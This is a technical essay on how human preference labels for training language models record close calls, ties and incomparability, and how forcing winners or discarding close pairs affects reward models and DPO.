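Horan's result about measurement is more useful. Choices determine the relative value of two responses only if the two are linked by a chain of imperfect discriminations, meaning comparisons in which the annotator sometimes picks the worse response. If Thorough always beats Curt, that comparison shows which is better but not by how much. But if Thorough beats Brief with odds of 2.5 to 1 and Brief beats Curt with odds of 4 to 1, then Thorough is worth ten times as much as Curt. Developers who discard all close pairs to get cleaner labels therefore lose the comparisons that set the scale of the rewards.

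### How many judgments it takes

Suppose we want to know whether annotators prefer Thorough to Brief at all, or split evenly. A standard statistical test accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, in either direction, and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true choice probability is *p*, the number of independent judgments needed is approximately

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

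| True choice probability | Score gap under Bradley–Terry | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 29 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 194 |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 780 |
| 52% | 0.08 | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.04 | about 19,600 |

Halving the preference rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect the preference. The same relationship applies to comparisons between whole systems. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) uses a different design and reports that distinguishing two text generators whose performance differs by 2 percentage points takes 5,000 or more human ratings. Adding 10,000 automated ratings halves the number of human ratings needed.

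Preference datasets usually contain one to five labels per pair, which is too few to detect even a 75% preference in any single pair. Collecting 194 labels for the same pair from one annotator wouldn't help much, because people remember their answers and the judgments would not be independent. Researchers have to use many annotators, and then face Thurstone's problem of a divided group.

An even split also can't prove that annotators have a strict threshold. If 4,900 judgments divide exactly in half, the 95% confidence interval still extends 1.4 percentage points either side of 50%, so a score gap of about 0.05 remains possible. It would be better to plot how often annotators choose the better response against the size of the quality difference, using pairs whose differences are known. With a strict threshold, the curve would stay flat at 50% and then jump, whereas with continuous noise it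 would rise steadily from a difference of zero.

### Measured thresholds for words and speech

*The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) estimates the smallest difference in sentiment that English speakers perceive between single words or short phrases. The study used 3,207 terms, such as "favor", "did not harm" and "increasingly difficult", presented in groups of four. Ten people per group picked the most positive term and the most negative one. A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. "Favor" scores 0.653 and "severe" −0.833.

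The researchers then plotted how often people judged the higher-scoring of two terms to be more positive against the difference in the terms' scores. They put the least perceptible difference at 0.069, the point above which they could say with 99.9% confidence that agreement was better than chance. By this standard, putting a negator such as "never" in front of a positive word made a perceptible difference in all 265 cases, but many phrases with a degree adverb such as "fairly" were not perceptibly different from the word alone.

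The 0.069 figure is the smallest difference at which the confidence bound on agreement clears 50%, so it depends partly on the amount of data and is not a 75% JND. With ten times as many annotations, the bound would be tighter and clear 50% at a smaller difference. If noise is continuous, the least perceptible difference would keep shrinking towards zero as annotations accumulated. The sentiment scores and agreement rates also come from the same judgments, so the plot's two axes are not independent.

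Speech researchers have a better scale, because they can add a measured amount of noise to a recording. Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, used an **adaptive staircase**, which adjusts the difficulty to each listener:

1. The listener hears two versions of a sentence. In the reference version the speech is 50 decibels above the noise, and in the other it is 35 decibels above.
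2. The listener picks the better one or answers that the difference is not detectable.
3. After two correct answers in a row, the gap shrinks by one decibel. After any wrong answer, it grows by one.
4. The test ends after seven changes of direction or 45 trials, and the average gap at the last six changes is the JND.

The staircase settles where the gap is as likely to shrink as to grow. At that point, two correct answers in a row have a probability of one half, so a single correct answer has a probability of √0.5, or 70.7%. This method needs far fewer trials than measuring a full psychometric function because most of its trials fall close to the threshold.

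The average JND for 19 listeners was 9.86 decibels in a silent room and 11.33 with street noise in the background. It was 12.4 with loudspeakers and 9.26 with the listeners' own headphones. The threshold therefore depends on both the person and the setting, and an annotator's threshold probably also depends on conditions such as reading on a phone or being at the end of a shift.

Naderi and Möller used their results to screen online workers with four test pairs. Average quality ratings from workers who got at least three right at a gap of 6 decibels correlated at 0.98 with laboratory ratings, compared with 0.92 for workers who failed. The difference was only weakly significant. A similar test for preference annotators would need pairs of responses whose difference in quality is known in advance.

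### The missing scale for model responses

No published study appears to have measured the just noticeable difference in quality between language-model responses. Related studies measure other things. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tests which visual differences AI models can detect, not what people notice in the models' answers. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, examine how many points apart two machine translation systems must score on an automatic metric before people notice a difference. Their results apply to whole systems, and a difference that is clear over thousands of translations may be undetectable in any one of them. In *LLM Challenge*, Salman announced a study by the company Katanemo on the point at which users "stop seeing a quality difference" between models. Participants rated one response at a time, mostly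 from 1 to 5, which measures satisfaction but not how well people can tell two responses apart.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the closest thing to a psychometric function for responses. It uses about 115,000 votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. An AI judge scored every response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and a statistical model separated the effect of accuracy from those of length, formatting and the chatbot's identity. With everything else equal, a user with average tastes picks a response that scores 10 over one that scores 7 in only 57% of comparisons, and one that scores 7 over one that scores 3 in 73%.

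By the formula above, it would take about 400 judgments to establish that users prefer the perfect answer to the one that scores 7. Users seem to notice much smaller differences in accuracy between bad answers than between good ones. The estimates give a rough 75% JND, the drop in accuracy at which the better answer wins three times in four. Starting from a perfect score, accuracy has to fall to between 3 and 4, while starting from 3, a fall of one to two points is enough.

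These are not thresholds in Fechner's sense, because each visitor voted once on a prompt and the curve therefore mixes differences between people with the noise in each person's judgments. By the model's estimate, 16% of users give accuracy no weight. An AI judge assigned the scores, and a second judge often disagreed with it about middling answers. Fradkin and colleagues also don't assume that the steps between scores are equal. A fall from 10 to 9 may be a smaller loss of accuracy than a fall from 3 to 2, in which case users could be equally sensitive at both ends of the scale.

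A JND for quality is hard to measure because quality has no physical scale. A weight's mass in grams doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so an experimenter can plot people's answers against it. A reward model's scores, however, come from people's choices. If we plotted choice probability against reward gap, a well-fitted model would give the logistic curve with a JND of 1.10, because the training loss is built on that curve.

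Some properties of a response, such as length, have a physical scale, but they are not the same as quality. Fradkin and colleagues find that users on average prefer longer responses, while 9% prefer shorter ones, so no amount of added length is an improvement for everyone. Researchers could instead damage a response in countable ways, such as by inserting one, two or five factual errors, and measure how often annotators pick the original. This would give a just-noticeable difference (JND) for factual errors, and a way to screen annotators as Naderi and Möller did. It would not show how many errors are as bad as a cold tone.

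### Many steps, each too small to notice

Luce's coffee cups also suggest a worry about training, which changes a language model through many small updates:

1. One update changes the model's responses so little that annotators can't tell the new version from the previous one.
2. Annotators who compare each version only with the previous one will therefore never object.
3. "Cannot tell apart" is not transitive, so the last version can be noticeably worse than the first.
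4. Training can therefore produce a model that annotators would have rejected if they had seen it next to the original.

The logic holds under a strict threshold and, for practical purposes, under continuous noise. Suppose each update lowers response quality by 0.02 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Annotators would prefer the earlier version 50.5% of the time, and detecting this preference would take over 78,000 judgments. After a hundred updates, the gap would be 2.0, so annotators would prefer the original 88% of the time, and about a dozen judgments would be enough to detect it.

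The large decline in the example depends on every update pushing quality in the same direction. If the small changes were random, some would improve the responses and others would worsen them, so the typical gap after a hundred updates would be ten times a single step rather than a hundred times. With that gap of 0.2, annotators would prefer the better version 55% of the time.

A reward model has no threshold of perception, so it can score two responses differently even when annotators can't tell them apart. Even a slight tilt towards longer responses, for example, affects every update. Whether annotators would object to the result depends on where the tilt came from. If their noise is continuous, faint preferences show up across thousands of labels, and the tilt may reflect what annotators want. If they have a strict threshold, their labels on close pairs contain no information about quality,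 and the tilt can come from a habit such as clicking the longer text.

Whether annotators can tell neighbouring versions of a model apart also depends partly on how similar the responses are. People compare similar options more accurately, as the experiments with rectangles and lotteries showed, so they might easily notice a useful line missing from an otherwise identical response. But two versions rarely produce responses that differ by only one line. Even a single model's responses to the same prompt vary, and Fradkin and colleagues find large differences in value between them. Comparing one response from each version would therefore mostly measure this random variation.

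The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that annotators only compare successive versions of the model. In ordinary RLHF, nobody compares one update with the next. The penalty for drift is measured from a frozen reference model, so it limits the total change as well as the size of each step. However, it measures change in the probabilities of responses, not in their quality. Developers can also ask annotators to compare the final model's responses with the original's.

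The argument is stronger across successive releases if a developer trains each release from the previous one, uses the previous one as the reference model and tests only against it. Suppose ten successive releases each lose 0.1 in quality. Each would win 47.5% of comparisons with its predecessor, and detecting the loss would take about 3,100 judgments each time. The tenth would win only 27% of comparisons with the release that preceded all ten, and about 35 judgments would be enough to detect the combined loss.

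## Indifference, incomparability and what a tie label records

Many annotation screens have a button marked "tie" or "about the same". An annotator who presses it when comparing Thorough and Brief could be in any of four states:

- **Equal value.** The annotator holds the two responses equally good, so any improvement to either would make it the better one. This is indifference in the strict sense.
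- **Undetected difference.** One response is better by the annotator's own standards, but by less than the just-noticeable difference (JND).
- **Incomparability.** Advice about the deposit and a ready-made sentence are different kinds of help, and the annotator has no rate at which to trade one for the other.
- **No wish to decide.** The annotator could compare the responses but would rather not, perhaps because the shift is nearly over.

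### The small-improvement test

Philosophers separate equality from incomparability by improving one option slightly. In an example by Joseph Raz, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and Raz thought that it would not. Applied to Thorough, Brief and Thorough+ (the draft with an extra line about forwarding post), the argument runs:

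1. Neither Thorough nor Brief is better than the other.
2. Thorough+ is better than Thorough.
3. Thorough+ is not better than Brief.
4. Therefore Thorough and Brief are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s, when Luce published it and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

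Philosophers disagree about what the result means. Some say it reflects ignorance, because one career is better but nobody knows enough to tell which. John Broome and others attribute it to vagueness, since "better" may have borderline cases just as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par", which is distinct from better, worse and equal. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one.

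An annotator would press the same button under each of these accounts, but their consequences differ. If the annotator can't choose because of ignorance, more time or a web search might settle the choice. If Rabinowicz is right, two annotators who pick opposite winners may both be judging well.

Whether two options are comparable also depends on the criterion. Two careers may be easy to rank on financial stability but incomparable on how much sense of purpose they give. An instruction such as "choose the response that a busy reader would want" can therefore remove many ties, but then the developer has made the trade-off for the annotator.

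### How a JND can produce the same result

Suppose Thorough is worth 0 to an annotator, Thorough+ 0.3 and Brief 0.5. Similar texts are easier to compare, so suppose the annotator notices differences above 0.1 between two drafts of the same response, but only differences above 1 between unlike responses. The annotator then prefers Thorough+ to Thorough and labels both drafts as tied with Brief. The three premises appear to hold, even though all the responses lie on a single scale of value.

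The improvement in the test must therefore be large enough for the annotator to notice between unlike responses. Let δ be the smallest difference they notice between such responses. If Thorough and Brief are tied, Thorough may be worth up to δ less than Brief, and its improved version wins once it is worth over δ more than Brief. So if the responses lie on one scale, an improvement of more than 2δ is always enough. If a response improved by that much still doesn't win, an undetected difference cannot be the reason.

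| State behind the tie | Small improvement against the original | Small improvement against Brief | Improvement above 2δ against Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value or undetected difference | improved version wins | usually a tie | improved version wins |
| Incomparability | improved version wins | tie | tie |
| No wish to decide | tie | tie | tie |

Asking annotators to compare the improved version with the original identifies those who do not want to decide, because they call even that pair a tie. Equal value and an undetected difference share a row because they feel the same to the annotator, and only a large number of judgments could tell them apart.

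The original options may still be incomparable even when the improved version wins. A legal career with ten times the pay might be better than a career as a clarinetist even if one with a modest raise would not be, so an improvement can be too large for the test as well as too small.

### Indecision revealed by choices

A forced choice cannot show whether someone is undecided. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that a choice straightforwardly reveals a preference only if we assume the person can compare all the options. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, drop that assumption and show that choice behaviour can still distinguish indifference from indecision.

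Suppose annotators may tick every response they would be content with. An indifferent annotator and an undecided one who see Thorough and Brief will each tick both. We then add Thorough+. The indifferent annotator ticks only Thorough+, which they find better than the other two. The undecided annotator ticks Thorough+ and Brief, but no longer Thorough.

The undecided annotator has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard rule of rational choice. Under that axiom, someone who accepts Thorough when Brief is available must also accept Thorough whenever both are on offer and they accept Brief. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom that permits the undecided pattern, because the annotator has chosen another option on the screen over Thorough. This in effect turns the small-improvement test into a test of behaviour.

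### Experiments that let people defer

In *Are preferences complete*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants commit to a lottery, commit to a sure amount of money, or keep both options open and choose a week later. Participants who committed earned a small bonus. Someone who was indifferent should commit and take the bonus, since either option would do. Enough participants gave up the bonus for the researchers to call preferences "significantly incomplete". But someone might also postpone because they expect to have a clearer idea of what they want in a week.

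In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) offered participants real headsets, in all 26 possible sets of two or more from five models. One group had to choose a headset from each set. The other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 or 50p if that decision counted. About a third of the second group deferred at least once. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before their final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more first. In the second experiment they could not try them, and they deferred about as often.

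The same study shows that people can decline to choose for reasons other than difficulty comparing the options. Some screens in the first experiment offered only one headset, and 58 participants declined at least one of those. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these participants from the analysis. A "can't decide" button on an annotation screen would presumably also collect some answers that don't reflect a hard comparison.

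Among people free to defer, 71% made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. This gap may overstate how much forcing a decision produces contradictions, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would have passed the same test, which shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

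*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a later experiment that offered both kinds of non-answer. It let 138 people choose one or more bundles of gift cards from each of 50 sets. Anyone who chose everything in a set received a bundle from it at random, which leaves an indifferent person no worse off. When a set had only two bundles, participants chose both 16% of the time.

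*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), another version of the same paper, adds a second group who could also defer. This group deferred on 7.4% of all sets and on about 12% of sets with two bundles. They chose every bundle in the set 6.9% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the group that could not defer.

Removing the option to defer therefore raised the share of "all of them" answers by only 1.6 percentage points, although people had deferred on 7.4% of sets when they could. If the groups were otherwise alike, most decisions people would have deferred became choices of some options but not all. On an annotation screen with a tie button but no way to decline, annotators would probably mark some incomparable pairs as ties and pick a winner in a larger number of them.

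Estimates of how common incomparability is depend on the method:

- Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, paid people according to preferences estimated from their choices, rather than the choices themselves. They found that 39% expressed incomplete preferences over gambles, and they distinguish these from indifference.
- In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl let participants leave the choice between two gambles to a random device. About half behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and intransitive indifference, the kind that a JND produces, could not explain the pattern.
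- Bouacida, an economist at Lancaster University, paid people a little extra for every additional task they were willing to accept. Indifference was widespread, and allowing for incomplete preferences or a JND did not explain any more of the choices.

The payment in Bouacida's experiment may explain part of the difference, since it gives people a reason to accept options they like slightly less. Deliberately choosing at random is also ambiguous. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces it to indifference, incomplete preferences and hedging to spread risk.

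None of these experiments used written responses. Choices between gambles or gift cards have consequences for the participant, whereas an annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question and has less reason to agonize over the choice.

### How often annotators call a tie

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments (18%) were ties. Each judgment compared a response written with access to the participant's personal memories with one written without it. Under the ordinary instructions for using memories, the tie rate was 21% when GPT-5.2 wrote the responses, 15% for Claude Opus 5 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's pairs also had the most lopsided results, with participants preferring the version without memories 60% of the time. A tie rate therefore depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the people judging them.

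One annotator often picks a winner where another records a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained staff and outside annotators labeled the same 209 pairs as good, same or bad, where "same" meant equal quality. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter or so, one group picked a winner and the other chose "same". One group may have noticed differences that the other missed, or been more willing to make a trade-off. This is at least as likely as the groups holding different values on all these pairs, which would have to be true if "same" always recorded equal value.

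### Draws between chatbots

Ties are more common among visitors' votes on the chatbot comparison site Arena. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of about 160,000 such votes, from three datasets, were draws.

Arena rankings usually borrow their treatment of draws from chess. Under the Elo system, each vote changes a chatbot's rating by

change = K × (result − expected result)

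Here the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K scales the change in rating. A chatbot rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. With K at 32, a draw lowers its rating by about 8 points and raises its opponent's by the same amount. In this formula, the draw counts as evidence that the two chatbots are closer in ability than their ratings imply.

Tang and colleagues tested this by going through the votes in order and predicting each one from the ratings so far, then repeating the process without updating ratings after draws. Skipping these updates improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though draws still counted among the outcomes to predict. The average relative gains were small, from 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system. The largest gain was for Elo on questions about images, where accuracy rose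 from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

The study also used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity, to see which ones produce draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had little effect, except that draws were 4 to 11% less common among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

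Tang and colleagues conclude that most draws do not show that two chatbots are equally able, but the two responses may still be equally good. If a visitor asks for the capital of France and both chatbots answer "Paris", the draw is a correct label for the responses but little evidence about the chatbots. A reward model scores responses, so the study is not a reason to discard ties from its training data.

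Visitors were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective questions, where good answers can differ in kind. If incomparability caused most draws, we would expect more draws on these questions. Either visitors rarely find such answers incomparable, or they pick one anyway, as most people in the gift card experiment seem to have done when they could not defer. The votes don't show which is true. The analysis also puts all draws in one category, so it does not separate draws between two good answers from draws between two bad ones.

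### What each set of buttons can record

The table shows which answer an attentive annotator would probably give in each state. An annotator who does not want to decide may press any button, so the last column shows the most natural one.

| Options besides naming a winner | Equal value | Undetected difference | Incomparability | No wish to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (forced choice) | a winner | a winner | a winner | a winner |
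| Tie | tie | tie | tie or a winner | tie |
| Tie, both bad | tie or both bad | tie or both bad | tie, both bad or a winner | tie |
| Graded strength with a midpoint | midpoint | midpoint | midpoint or "slightly better" | midpoint |
| Equally good, cannot say | equally good | equally good | cannot say | cannot say |
| Equally good, cannot compare, skip | equally good | equally good | cannot compare | skip |

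A "both bad" button records the level of quality, which a plain tie leaves out, but it doesn't distinguish the four states from one another. It can also hide a preference, since one of two bad responses may be much worse than the other.

Grading the strength of a preference is useful only for pairs that have a winner. The midpoint of the scale that Afsharrad and colleagues describe merges all four states.

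The separate "unable to compare" answer in Christiano and colleagues' study comes closest to recording incomparability. But a person might choose it because neither clip shows anything relevant, or because they were not paying attention. If there were a skip button, some of these people would use it instead. The last row of the table combines it with the other two.

Annotators cannot tell equal value from a difference they fail to detect, so no button can separate the two. But separate judgments on each quality, like the seven in *From Feelings to Metrics*, can help identify incomparability. If an annotator marks all seven as ties, the responses are probably equal or too close to tell apart. If Thorough wins on completeness, Brief wins on clarity and the overall answer is a tie, the two advantages may cancel exactly or may be incomparable. Developers could run the small-improvement test only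 on pairs with split judgments like these, which would cost far less than running it on every tie.

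## What happens when close pairs are given a forced winner or discarded

Suppose an annotator can barely choose between Thorough and Brief. A developer who trains only on winners and losers can record the annotator's pick as a clear win, which adds noise to the training data, or drop the pair, which removes information about which differences don't matter.

### The gradient on a close pair

The Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), has the derivative −σ(−Δ), where Δ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. Each training step therefore raises the winner relative to the loser, with a strength of σ(−Δ):

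| Current gap in favour of the labelled winner | Strength of the gradient |
|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 |

A pair with equal scores contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as a pair that the reward model already separates by 3. If half the pairs in a dataset have equal scores and the other half are separated by 3, the equal pairs supply 91% of the total gradient. A label that contradicts a confident score has the largest effect.

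If *n* annotators judge the same pair and *k* of them pick Thorough, the gradients add up to

k × σ(−Δ) − (n − k) × σ(Δ) = k − nσ(Δ)

This sum is zero when σ(Δ) = k/n. With ten labels split five to five, the scores settle at a gap of zero. A gap of 1.1 in either direction produces a gradient of 2.5 back towards zero. With a single label, the sum is 1 − σ(Δ), which is positive at every gap, so the gap keeps growing. If the gap starts at zero and each step moves it by a tenth of the gradient, it reaches 1.1 after roughly 30 steps, 2.2 after 100 and 4.6 after 1,000.

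Developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data, so a single label rarely pushes its own pair that far, and labels on similar pairs affect the same scores. If annotators break ties at random, these labels cancel out and the network correctly learns a gap near zero. If they break 60% of ties in favour of the longer text, the network learns to score the longer text 0.41 higher, even though length didn't affect anyone's opinion.

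### DPO and labels treated as certain

A single label can have a more extreme effect under DPO. At the optimum, the policy's odds of writing A rather than B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

where *p* is the probability that people choose A. If 80% of people prefer Thorough, the odds rise by a factor of 4 when β is 1 and by a factor of 16 when β is 0.5. The developer can thus use β to control how far the policy moves.

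Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this control fails when a dataset makes preferences look certain. With one label per pair, every recorded winner has won 100% of its comparisons, so p / (1 − p) and any power of it are infinite. The best policy therefore never writes the losing response, whatever the value of β. If the true preference is 80%, one label in five will name Brief, and in those cases DPO would eliminate the response that most people prefer. On an exact tie, it would eliminate one of two equally good responses. Three labels per pair only partly solve the problem, because at 80% all three agree about half the time.

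Fitting the same labels exactly would also require an infinite gap between a reward model's scores. In practice, reward models underfit such labels, so their scores stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the policy close to the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. They propose IPO, which uses the choice probability instead of its log-odds. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains effective.

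*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes DPO for treating the single label on a close pair as certain, even when each response has about a 50% chance of being chosen.

The result applies to a policy that can set the probability of each response separately and trains until the loss can go no lower. Language models share parameters across responses, and developers usually stop training before that point. The paper's experiments use simple bandit problems, in which a policy picks from a set of actions instead of writing text.

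### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them. Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The results below are for the smaller model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the annotator's choice higher.

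| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Held-out pairs whose predicted winner changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The average reward gap shrank much faster than accuracy fell. The gap halved when Wu flipped 16.3% of labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. Flipping a share *s* of labels at random turns a choice probability of *p* into (1 − 2s)p + s. With 30% flipped, a 75% preference for Thorough becomes 60% and the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.41, but Thorough still wins. Random flipping at any rate below 50% preserves the order of the responses, and accuracy depends only on that order. If policy training also depends on the size of the gaps, steady accuracy gives a developer little reassurance. Some pairs did change winners, although two training runs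 on identical data would also disagree about some pairs.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Flipping the largest-gap pairs left most of the signal intact and changed the smaller model's predicted winner in 23% of held-out pairs. Flipping the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed 40% of the smaller model's predictions, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Wu concludes that errors do the most damage on ambiguous pairs, where people are also most likely to make them.

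However, these pairs can't have been ties to the annotators. Labels on true ties are random, and reversing random labels leaves them random. If flipping the low-gap pairs destroyed the signal, their original labels must have contained considerable information about what annotators prefer. In this experiment, "close" means that a reward model gave the two responses similar scores, and the smaller model picks the wrong winner in about a third of held-out pairs even when trained on the original labels. Many of the low-gap pairs may therefore have been easy for people but hard for the model. This makes the experiment better evidence against discarding pairs that a reward model scores similarly than against forcing a winner on real ties.

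Wu also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The test used 200 prompts with 64 responses each, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as the judge of all picks. Picking with the model trained on unflipped labels raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model's own score for its picks rose with the number of responses available, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement. The model trained on 50% flipped labels, which contain no information, tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

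The judge in this test was a reward model, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with people. Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or DPO. The larger model tolerated twice as many flipped labels as the smaller one, and commercial reward models are larger than both. The original labels also contain errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on about 63% of pairs, and Wu uses this figure to estimate existing noise of 10–15%. If researchers and annotators made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%.

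### Forced winners and discarding compared

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compared the two options directly. They trained a translation model with DPO:

1. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them.
2. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair.
3. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the forced winner.
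4. One training run used only the clear pairs, and another used clear and tied pairs in equal numbers.

Discarding the tied pairs gave better translations at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also gave better summaries in a second experiment, where about 15% of pairs were ties.

The policy trained without ties was much worse at recognizing them, though. The researchers converted each policy's implicit rewards into a verdict of win or tie on new pairs. With β at 0.1, the results were:

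| | Trained on clear pairs only | Trained on clear and tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs classified correctly | 87% | 72% |
| Tied pairs classified correctly | 33% | 62% |
| Standard deviation of reward gaps on tied pairs | 13.2 | 4.8 |

Both policies had an average gap close to zero on tied pairs, but the policy trained only on clear pairs gave most individual ties a choice probability near 0 or 1. A gap of 13.2 means odds of more than 500,000 to 1 between two translations that the metric scored almost identically.

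The forced winners also kept the policy closer to the reference model. If the true choice probability is 50%, DPO's optimum leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, so tied pairs limit how much the policy changes. They also slow the learning of real preferences, which may explain why the translations were worse. Losses that treat ties as a separate outcome avoided most of this trade-off in the same experiments.

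Translations were classed as tied using an automatic metric, and the forced winner scored slightly higher on that metric. Forced choices could do more harm when human annotators break ties by habit.

### Who discards close pairs

Meta discarded close pairs when it trained Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the DPO data included only pairs whose winner annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better". Meta also removed pairs of similar responses from the reward model's training data, and dropped a loss term that had favored larger score gaps for stronger preferences.

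Chen and colleagues name Qwen2, a model from Alibaba, as another example, but its method is different. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that in the online stage of training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a pair. This avoids most close pairs without a rule against them, but if all the responses are about equally good, the pair still gets a forced winner. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers of the later model used the spread of reward scores to order prompts in reinforcement learning.

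Nvidia and the researchers behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also left close pairs out of their reward models' training data.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 handles near ties

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Their human annotators discarded any pair for which they could not determine a preference. In some of these pairs, the user had asked a vague question and both responses were requests for clarification, worded differently.

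They gave other uncertain pairs more attention. In each round, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked. For each of these, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs for language models to label, and the number rose as the probability the reward model gave to the correct winner fell. They retrieved eight pairs if that probability was 50% or less, four at 55% and one at 95%. They gave the language models human-labelled examples of similar pairs before the labelling.

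For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the researchers relied mainly on automatic checks. One check accepts a pair with its existing label if the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability above 50%. A near tie at 51% therefore keeps its forced winner, while a pair at 49% goes to language models for a new judgment. These checks remove labels that conflict with other judgments, whether or not the responses are close.

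Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been mislabelled rather than tied. In a test on an early version of the data, reward models averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks when trained on the original pairs and 79.0 when trained on the filtered ones. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 83.0. People who checked a sample of the reversed pairs agreed with the new label 92% of the time. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping ties, because the filtering removed wrong labels and ambiguous pairs together. Liu and colleagues caution that not all discarded pairs are wrong or useless.

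### What discarding loses

Discarding close pairs can distort the reward scale. Suppose 100 annotators compare Thorough and Brief, and the developer keeps only the answers that say "clearly better":

| | Thorough | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 30 | 5 |
| Slightly better | 45 | 20 |

Across all the answers, Thorough has a 75% choice probability and a reward gap of 1.10. Keeping only the "clearly better" answers raises these to 86% and 1.79. Training a policy on the larger gap moves it as far from the reference model as cutting β by almost 40% would, even though no annotator has changed their opinion.

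Discarding close pairs can also change which prompts are in the data. Draws on Arena were more common on easy and objective questions, so dropping ties would remove many simple questions that both chatbots answered correctly. If a developer averages several labels before filtering, a pair on which annotators strongly disagree can look the same as one where none of them can choose between the responses.

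When close pairs are discarded, the most important information lost is which differences don't matter. A reward model that sees only clear pairs may learn that detail is good, but not that two equally detailed answers are equally good when they present their points in a different order. It has to extrapolate to such pairs, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that DPO can be far too confident when it does this.

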